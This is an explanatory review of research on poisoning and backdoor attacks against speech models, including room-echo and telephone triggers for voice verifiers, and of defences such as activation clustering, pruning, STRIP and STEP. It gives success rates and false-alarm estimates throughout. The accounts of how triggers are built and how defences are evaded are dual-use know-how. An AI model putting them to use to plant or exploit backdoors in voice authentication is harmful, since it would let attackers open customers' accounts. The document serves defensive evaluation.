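The short noise that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2022 was an earlier trigger meant for physical use, designed to allow for distortion in the room. Guo and colleagues list the attack as effective over the air but not by telephone. Chen and colleagues made their own version and tested it on three keyword spotters and three speaker identification models. It succeeded between 35% and 98% of the time, often well below its digital results. In the same comparison, an audible tone and an ultrasonic pulse lost much of their effect. Ordinary background noise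 still worked as a trigger, but poisoning with it made two of the six models noticeably less accurate on normal speech. Chen and colleagues were testing rival methods and had their own attack to promote, which is a reason for some caution about the exact gaps.

### A room's echo as the trigger

Chen and colleagues' own attack, TrojanRoom, uses the distortion that spoils other triggers. They trained models to link the echo of a particular room with a chosen answer, so an attacker only has to speak in that room to trigger the backdoor.

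The team played recorded speech in five rooms, with the loudspeaker 1.5 metres from the microphone. The simpler tests used 200 commands and 1,000 longer utterances per room, and the harder ones used 700 and 2,500. The attack's average success rates were 92.9–98.5% on the keyword spotters and 97.4–100% on the speaker identification models. In one room, the team moved the loudspeaker to 41 positions, some more than five metres from the microphone. At the weakest position, the attack succeeded 63.4% of the time on commands and 86.1% on speaker identification. It tended to do worse close to the microphone, where the echo is faint compared with the direct sound.

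Five volunteers whose voices were not in the training data also took part. Each spoke 200 commands and 50 longer utterances from 1.5 metres away. The average attack success rate ranged from 43.4% to 95.1% on commands and from 85.7% to 100% on speaker identification. This is the only one of the four physical studies in which people activated the backdoor by speaking, without a loudspeaker.

The attack depends heavily on the room. When the team applied the echo of another room with similar dimensions and walls, success fell to 36.7–68.8% for commands and 41.7–91.7% for speakers. It fell much further with dissimilar rooms, and completely rearranging the furniture also caused a large drop. An attacker would need to know in advance which room a device would be in, which is plausible for a voice-controlled lock in a particular office but not for a model that thousands of strangers might download.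 The speaker tests used a fixed list of 100 or 250 people, so they don't show that the attacker could pass as someone who enrolled later.

### *MasterKey* over the telephone

Of these teams, only Guo and colleagues sent a trigger through a telephone network. They called a second phone, played the trigger towards the calling phone and gave the audio received at the other end to six poisoned models. In some tests, they had poisoned the models with an estimate of how the trigger would sound after a call. Without this step, the attack was notably less effective over the phone.

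With it, the paper reports, the attack consistently reached an 80% success rate on all six models, but the next paragraph gives an average of "over 60%" for the same six. In the earlier digital test, where the models learned to compare embeddings, the average was 82.6%. If the telephone figure was 80%, the call barely reduced the success rate, but if it was nearer 60%, the call prevented about a quarter of the successes, and the paper's claim that the network's impact was "minimal" is too strong.

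Even an average of 60% would be well above the trigger's average of about 20% on the six clean encoders in the digital test. But Guo and colleagues don't report how often clean encoders accepted the trigger after a telephone call, so it's unclear how much the backdoor contributed for ECAPA and VGG-M, which were easy to fool even without it.

The enrolled speakers came from TIMIT and LibriSpeech, whose recordings are much clearer than telephone speech. A bank's customers usually enrol over the phone, so their voiceprints would contain some of the same distortion as the trigger and might match it more closely. The distortion might also make strangers sound more alike to the system, and the bank would then need a stricter threshold. The reported results don't include how reliably genuine users could log in by telephone.

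### Which checks did the tests leave out?

None of these teams attacked a commercial verifier, and none of their tests included a challenge phrase, a limit on attempts or a second factor. Chen and colleagues tested two liveness detectors, which they built from published designs.

With a challenge phrase, the service asks the caller to say something unpredictable and checks the words as well as the voice. If it asks for six random digits, a recording made in advance will almost never match, because there are a million possible sequences. The sentence that Guo and colleagues played would fail. Their backdoor also responds to other sentences in the same synthetic voice, so the attack could still work if the attacker produced the right words during the call. Guo and colleagues note that services impose a time limit and ignore speech that arrives too late. A fixed passphrase is much weaker, because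 the attacker can prepare it beforehand. A challenge also does little against a trigger that accompanies live speech, such as background noise or a room's echo, because the attacker can say the requested words.

A liveness check looks for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker instead of a person. VOID, one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, relies on loudspeakers distributing energy across frequencies differently from a human mouth. Echoes can also help, because a recording played aloud contains echoes from both the room where it was recorded and the room where it plays. *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection*, a paper from Pindrop, proposes distinguishing live from replayed speech by how unevenly the estimated room response affects different frequencies.

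On a standard collection of genuine and replayed speech, VOID had an equal error rate of 19.2% and the other detector, a neural network called LCNN, had 12.7%. On TrojanRoom the rates rose to 42.3% and 39.4%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. Chen and colleagues correctly describe this as getting past liveness detection, but both halves of the test consisted of live speech, so there were no recordings to detect. The result shows that a liveness check can't stop an attacker who speaks in person. The test didn't include triggers played through a loudspeaker.

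To see roughly how much such a check could weaken *MasterKey*, suppose a verifier accepts the trigger for 80% of accounts and a detector misses 19.2% of replayed recordings. If the two results are independent, the attacker gets past both

0.80 × 0.192 = 15%

of the time. A detector that performs this poorly would also turn away about one genuine caller in five, so a bank might choose a more lenient setting and catch fewer attacks. Telephone distortion could change both figures.

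Limits on attempts are a serious obstacle to the method of Zhai and colleagues, in which the attacker may have to play up to 20 triggers on one account. They are less effective against *MasterKey*, in which the attacker plays the same recording each time against a voiceprint that hasn't changed, so a trigger that fails once will often fail again. Most of the accounts it can open will open on the first try, so locking an account after three failures would do little to stop the attacker. Counting failures across accounts would be more useful, because an attacker who tried 100 accounts with an 80% success rate would leave about 20 rejected calls, perhaps from the same number or with the same audio.

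A bank that requires a second factor for every login, such as a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, would keep out an attacker who had only the trigger, although the voice check itself would be no harder to fool.

### A poisoned model on the end of a phone line

Guo and colleagues had no verification server connected to the telephone network, so they used the receiving phone as a stand-in for one. They placed a real call, but they had downloaded and poisoned the model themselves. The test shows what may happen after a provider adopts a poisoned model. It does not show that any provider has adopted one or would.

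The difference is easier to see if we divide an attack on a real account into three parts:

chance of access = a × v × c

The attacker's chance of gaining access is a × v × c, where a is the chance that the provider's working system contains the backdoor, v is the chance that the trigger then passes the voice check over the phone, and c is the chance that the attacker gets past everything else. The telephone experiment estimates only v, which amounts to assuming that a and c are both 1. If v is 80% but a is 5% and c is 10%, the chance of access is 0.4%. These values of a and c are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. For someone who already controls a provider's training system, a could be close to 1.

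A provider could get a much better estimate of v without putting customers at risk. It could poison a private copy of its verifier, enrol consenting staff by telephone and call the copy with the normal threshold and liveness check in place. It could then make the same calls to an unpoisoned copy to see how much of the result came from the backdoor.

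## Can a backdoor be found or removed?

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the recordings the deployed system receives. Some methods have caught nearly every poisoned recording in a test. But researchers have tried most of these methods on only a few attacks, and rarely on speaker verifiers.

### Screening the training data

Most data filters rely on the separability assumption, which is that recordings with a trigger form a separate group from genuine recordings with the same label in a network's activations, the values it computes internally. Suppose a keyword dataset contains many recordings labelled "stop", and some of them are other words with a trigger added. A network trained on this data classifies all of them as "stop", but it relies on the word in the genuine recordings and the trigger in the altered ones, so their activations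 should differ.

Activation clustering looks for poisoned recordings without needing an example of the trigger. The developer first trains a trial model on the suspect data, then collects its activations for every recording with a given label and reduces each recording's activations to a few numbers. A standard algorithm uses these numbers to divide the recordings into two clusters by similarity. If one cluster looks poisoned, the developer deletes it and trains the real model on the rest.

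A related method, spectral signatures, gives each recording a score. As Huang and colleagues explain it, poisoned recordings should shift the average activations for their label, which makes them outliers. Write h(x) for the activations of recording x, μ for the average over all recordings with the same label, and v for the direction in which those activations vary most. Then

score(x) = ((h(x) − μ) · v)²

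The developer removes the recordings with the highest scores.

Guo and colleagues tried activation clustering on two attacks against speaker verifiers. It found all the poisoned recordings from the grouped-tone attack by Zhai and colleagues at poisoning rates from 2% to 15%. On Guo and colleagues' own attack, *MasterKey*, it found only 28% of the poisoned recordings at a rate of 15%, and 8% at a rate of 2%. The tones formed a separate group, whereas the average-voice trigger in *MasterKey* lies among ordinary voices.

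The team therefore proposed a filter for their own attack. The defender runs the dataset through a clean encoder, computes the average embedding, and removes any recording unusually close to it. In a test with 2,500 ordinary recordings from 50 speakers and 50 poisoned ones, the filter removed all of the poisoned recordings and none of the others. This is plausible, because a real person's recording is rarely that close to the average. But 50 speakers is a small sample, and the same people designed the attack and the filter. The filter also checks only the area near the average, so it complements activation clustering rather than replacing it.

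### When other differences hide the poison

Fortier and colleagues tested the separability assumption on their speech language model. They ran activation clustering on the encoder's output for four attacks, which targeted transcription, gender, age and emotion. With two clusters, the method missed the poisoned recordings in every attack, and in most cases it split the recordings by the speaker's gender instead. In the age attack, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned, so deleting it would have removed mostly genuine recordings, nearly all of them from men.

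Some simple statistics help to explain this. If two groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the data, and their centres are a distance d apart, the variance due to the difference between them is

p(1 − p)d²

If the averages of two groups are a distance d apart, the variance between the groups is 0.25d² for equal numbers of men and women, but only 0.0475d² for poisoned recordings that make up 5% of a label. The poisoned recordings would have to lie about 2.3 times as far from the clean ones as men's voices lie from women's before they contributed more variance.

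The share of poisoned recordings within one label matters here, and it can be much higher than the overall poisoning rate. Clustering missed the altered recordings in the emotion attack, even though all of them were labelled "angry". The poisoning rate was 7.5%, so if the six emotions were about equally common, more than a quarter of the "angry" recordings were poisoned.

With four clusters instead of two, the poisoned recordings fell into a cluster of their own in all four attacks. However, Fortier and colleagues arrived at four by trial and error, and they could check the result because they had planted the poison. A developer would see four clusters without knowing which to delete. In the emotion attack, two of the clusters reflected gender, and 84% of the recordings in another were of people saying "It's eleven o'clock", one of the dataset's 12 scripted sentences. Listening to a few recordings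 from each cluster would have revealed the poisoned one here, because the trigger was an audible typewriter click. Listening would help less with a trigger that people can't hear.

These results come from a model trained on several tasks at once. A keyword spotter needs to encode less information about gender, so poisoned recordings may stand out more clearly in its activations.

### Screening for one known trigger

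A developer who knows what a trigger sounds like can search the audio for it. In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues built a system that detects the *PBSM* trigger, a raised pitch and a hidden burst of sound. It checks users' recordings at enrolment, before a voice authentication service adds them to its training data.

The first stage measures the energy in the burst's frequency range and flags moments when it is well above the recording's average. It also combines the pitch, the high-frequency energy and the variation in both into a single score. If enough of a user's recordings look suspicious, the system marks the account as triggered, and it leaves unclear cases for a person to review. In the second stage, a small neural network checks the accounts again. It also looks for the triggerless attack described earlier, which replaces a customer's recordings.

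The team used 2,218 accounts from LibriSpeech and 988 from VoxCeleb, each with ten three-second recordings. They put the trigger in all ten recordings of 5% of the accounts, and replaced half the recordings in another 5%. They report that, with the defence in place, the attack success rate was 4.17% on LibriSpeech, 11.11% on VoxCeleb and 15.22% on the two combined. The first stage took four to six seconds per account.

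"Attack success" here appears to mean that the system overlooked a triggered account, not that anyone logged in as a customer. The test sets had 534 LibriSpeech accounts and 204 VoxCeleb accounts, of which only about 27 and ten, respectively, would have contained the trigger. A rate of 4.17% is one in 24 and 11.11% is one in nine, so each may represent a single missed account.

Mohammadi and colleagues compare these results with a success rate of 95–100% without a defence. They took that range from an earlier paper on short spoken commands and did not measure it on their own system, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

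The screen also created extra work, because its first stage wrongly flagged 28 of roughly 940 VoxCeleb accounts without the trigger and set aside another 59, or about 9% altogether. The team tested only one trigger, using a screen built around that trigger's features, so the results show little about how well the screen would detect an unfamiliar one.

### Pruning a finished model

A developer who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to screen, but can prune the model by switching off some of its neurons. This is based on the assumption that the backdoor and the ordinary task mostly use different neurons. The developer runs clean speech through the model and removes neurons that hardly respond, in the hope that they serve the backdoor.

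Yun and colleagues tried this on FAB, their siren attack, and measured the share of words that a speech recognition system got wrong.

| Neurons removed | Errors without the siren | Errors with the siren |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

Removing 60% of the neurons greatly weakened the backdoor but doubled the errors on ordinary speech. The siren still added 14 percentage points to the error rate, compared with three on an unpoisoned encoder.

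The choice would be harder for a real developer, who doesn't know the trigger and can see only the middle column. To them, each round of pruning makes the system worse with no visible benefit. A developer willing to accept a small loss of accuracy might stop pruning at 20%, where the siren still ruins almost every transcript.

The test covered only speech recognition, so the balance might differ for a speaker verifier. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which pruning still left the pitch-and-burst trigger with an attack success rate of about 65%. Clean fine-tuning, the other common repair, also had mixed results in the tests described earlier.

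Some defences for image and text models assume that the backdoor has a target label. Yun and colleagues judged these defences unsuitable for FAB, which has no target label. A universal trigger against a speaker verifier poses a similar problem.

### Testing each recording as it arrives

A service can also act when a recording reaches the working system, most simply by altering every recording a little to try to damage any trigger. Yun and colleagues tested this by deleting between 10% and 40% of each recording's frames. The error rate on recordings with the siren never fell below 98%, probably because enough of the siren remained. The error rate on ordinary speech rose from 11.4% to 12.9% with 10% of the frames deleted, and to 83.2% with 40% deleted.

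STRIP, a method first developed for images, tries to detect a trigger in a recording but does not remove it. It mixes the incoming recording with several clean ones and checks the model's output for each mixture. Mixing two people's speech should lower a speaker identification model's confidence. If the recording contains a strong trigger, the model may keep outputting the attacker's chosen label with high confidence.

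STRIP measures this uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives label i a probability pᵢ, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose there are three possible speakers. An ordinary mixture might produce probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which give an entropy of 1.57. A mixture with a trigger might produce 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which give an entropy of 0.16. STRIP flags recordings whose average entropy is unusually low. It needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

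It also works only if the trigger survives the mixing. A tone often does, because it remains audible under a second voice. Mixing more easily disrupts the echo of a particular room or an emotional way of speaking, and the model's prediction then becomes as uncertain as it would be for a clean recording mixed the same way.

### What does STEP add?

In *STEP*, a March 2026 preprint, Wang, Chen and colleagues look for two signs of a trigger. The first, taken from STRIP, is that a triggered recording may keep its label when mixed with other speech. The second is that it may lose its label after a mild change that wouldn't affect ordinary speech. A good model should recognise a speaker despite some added noise or a different echo, but the same change may break a trigger that depends on exact acoustic details.

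For each recording, STEP makes 15 mixtures with other people's speech, five at each of three strengths, and counts how often the label changes. It then makes 11 altered copies that keep the words and the voice, using noise, echo, filtering, resampling or a change of speed, and counts the label changes again. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary recording might change label in 12 of the 15 mixtures and one of the 11 altered copies. A recording with a tone trigger might change label in only one mixture, and one with a room-echo trigger might change label in eight of the altered copies. Either test alone could therefore miss a trigger.

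Two detectors learn from clean recordings what normal results look like, one for the mixtures and one for the altered copies. Each gives a higher score to a recording that departs further from the normal pattern. STEP combines the two scores and gives more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech. If the variance is σ₁² for the mixtures and σ₂² for the altered copies, then

weight of the mixture score = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

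With variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the mixture score would get 80% of the weight.

STEP needs only the label that the model returns, 26 extra queries for each recording, and a set of clean recordings for reference. A customer of a speech service could therefore use it without access to the model's weights, training data or probabilities, although it would be expensive if the service charges by the query.

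Wang and colleagues tested STEP on seven attacks against an x-vector model that identifies 251 speakers. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the equal error rate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector 100%. The equal error rate here is the detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses triggered recordings as often as it flags clean ones.

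| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97% / 0.77% | 99.97% / 0.51% |
| Environmental sound | 100% / 0.12% | 99.85% / 0.31% |
| Ultrasound | 99.97% / 0.52% | 100% / 0.06% |
| Raised pitch and hidden burst | 91.61% / 14.51% | 97.34% / 8.47% |
| Musical effect | 88.42% / 18.97% | 94.96% / 8.13% |
| Emotion | 76.56% / 29.67% | 97.65% / 6.78% |
| Room echo | 76.23% / 30.19% | 95.67% / 7.53% |
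| Average | 90.39% / 13.54% | 97.92% / 4.54% |

STRIP already works well on added sounds, so STEP's main gain is on triggers that change the speech itself. Most of that gain comes from the altered copies. When Wang and colleagues used only the mixtures, the AUROC for the emotion trigger was 56.61%, little better than guessing. When they used only the altered copies, it was 94.37%, but the AUROC for the steady tone fell to 89.52%.

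LibriSpeech's sampling rate is too low for ultrasound, so the near-perfect result for the ultrasonic trigger probably involved a lower tone or converted audio. The team also used a 20% poisoning rate for every backdoor, much higher than in many of the attacks described earlier. The tests might give different results for a backdoor planted with less poisoned data, and the direction of the difference is hard to predict.

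Three detectors designed for images did badly on the same seven attacks. NEO, which masks short stretches of a recording, and SCALE-UP, which changes its volume, did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues say SCALE-UP failed because speech models often adjust the volume of each recording, which cancels the change. The third, TeCo, had an average AUROC of 22.82%, meaning it usually rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its scores would have helped on six of the attacks, but a defender without examples of the triggers wouldn't know to do that.

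STEP worked about as well on ECAPA-TDNN, with an average equal error rate of 3.59%. It was less accurate on two simpler keyword spotters, with rates of 10.6% and 11.7%.

### Does it work on verifiers and over the air?

On a speaker verifier, STEP checks whether altering a recording changes the decision to accept or reject it. Mixing a genuine customer's accepted recording with a stranger's voice should often cause a rejection, but a recording with a strong trigger may still pass. The service could test only accepted recordings, because an attacker gains nothing from a rejected call.

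In a test with a d-vector encoder and speakers outside its training data, STEP had an AUROC of 99.8% and an equal error rate of 1.2%. The test included only the attack by Zhai and colleagues, which uses steady tones, among the easiest triggers for STEP to detect. The result doesn't show how well STEP would detect *MasterKey*, whose trigger is a spoken sentence.

Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones. The triggers were a tone, an environmental sound and a room echo. The backdoor worked on all 90 recordings tested on a speaker identification model and about 85 of the 90 tested on a keyword spotter. STEP flagged every recording on which the backdoor worked.

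The 180 recordings came from only 60 samples, each captured by three phones, so they are not 180 independent trials. All of them contained a trigger, so the test can't show how often STEP would flag ordinary speech recorded in the same room.

### How many false alarms would a bank get?

An equal error rate of 4.54% sounds low, but almost all of a bank's callers are honest. Suppose that one call in 100,000 contains a trigger. If the detector flags 4.54% of clean calls and catches 95.46% of triggered ones, then

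false alarms per attack caught = (99,999 × 0.0454) / 0.9546 ≈ 4,756

A bank that refused every flagged caller would turn away thousands of customers to stop one attacker. Even at the 1.2% rate from the verification test, the bank would get about 1,215 false alarms for each attack caught.

The error rate could be higher than 4.54% in practice, because that figure is an average of seven equal error rates, each measured at the threshold that suits that attack. A bank would have to choose one threshold from clean calls without knowing which trigger to expect, and the detector might then miss more of the harder triggers.

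The bank could set a much stricter threshold, such as one that gives only ten false alarms in 100,000 calls, a rate of 0.01%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many attacks STEP catches at that rate, and the number could be very different for a tone and a room echo. It can't be worked out from the AUROC either, which averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no bank would use.

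The consequences of a flag matter as much as the rate. If the bank asks flagged callers for a one-time code, about one honest caller in 22 has to provide one, which many banks might accept. The enrolment screen by Mohammadi and colleagues has a similar problem with false flags. In their tests, 5% of accounts contained the trigger. If only one account in 1,000 did, a false-flag rate of 3% would produce about 30 wrongly flagged accounts for each account that contained the trigger.

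### How do the defences compare?

The cheapest defences tend to need the most knowledge or access. The table leaves out clean fine-tuning.

| Defence | Access needed | Main cost | Attacks tested in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training data and a trained network's activations | Training a trial model, then reviewing clusters | Two on verifiers, four on a speech language model |
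| Average-voice filter | Training data and a clean encoder | One pass through the data | *MasterKey* only |
| Pitch-and-burst screen | Users' recordings and knowledge of the trigger | Four to six seconds per account, plus manual review | One trigger, and replaced recordings |
| Pruning | The model's weights and some clean speech | Lower accuracy on ordinary speech | FAB, on speech recognition |
| Deleting frames | Incoming recordings | Lower accuracy on ordinary speech | FAB, on speech recognition |
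| STRIP | The model's probabilities and clean recordings | Ten extra queries per recording in the comparison above | Seven on speaker identification |
| STEP | The model's labels and clean recordings | 26 extra queries per recording | The same seven, and one on a verifier |

STEP has the broadest evidence behind it and needs the least access, but nearly all of that evidence comes from its creators. Independent tests would be more convincing, especially with triggers that weren't used to design it.

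Attackers can also study published defences. Fortier and colleagues note that researchers have already built attacks to defeat filters that rely on separability. Huang and colleagues report that their attack on keyword spotters largely withstood five defences, including spectral signatures, pruning and STRIP. Wang and colleagues argue that evading both of STEP's tests at once would be difficult, but they didn't test STEP against an attacker who knew about it, which they describe as an open problem. A high detection rate on older attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

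### What can a builder reasonably do?

A company can log the source of each outside recording it collects, so that it can retrain without any source that later becomes suspect. Activation clustering is worth running with several different numbers of clusters, provided that someone listens to samples from each cluster and checks them against their labels before deleting anything. For a speaker verifier, the average-voice filter adds little work if the company already has an encoder it trusts.

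Checking where a downloaded model came from comes before trying to repair it, because replacing a doubtful file with the original is more reliable than pruning it. The builder can then compare the two files on ordinary speech, separately for each task and class. If no trusted original exists, fine-tuning the whole encoder on varied clean speech is a sensible precaution. Pruning makes sense only if some loss of accuracy is acceptable, and a good score afterwards doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

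Once the service is running, the company can set STEP's threshold using its own customers' calls, which include their usual phones and background noise. The company should respond to a flagged call with a second authentication factor or a human review, and look for similar flagged calls across accounts. Liveness checks add some protection against triggers played through a loudspeaker. A bank can require the second factor for payments and changes to contact details even when the detector doesn't flag the call.
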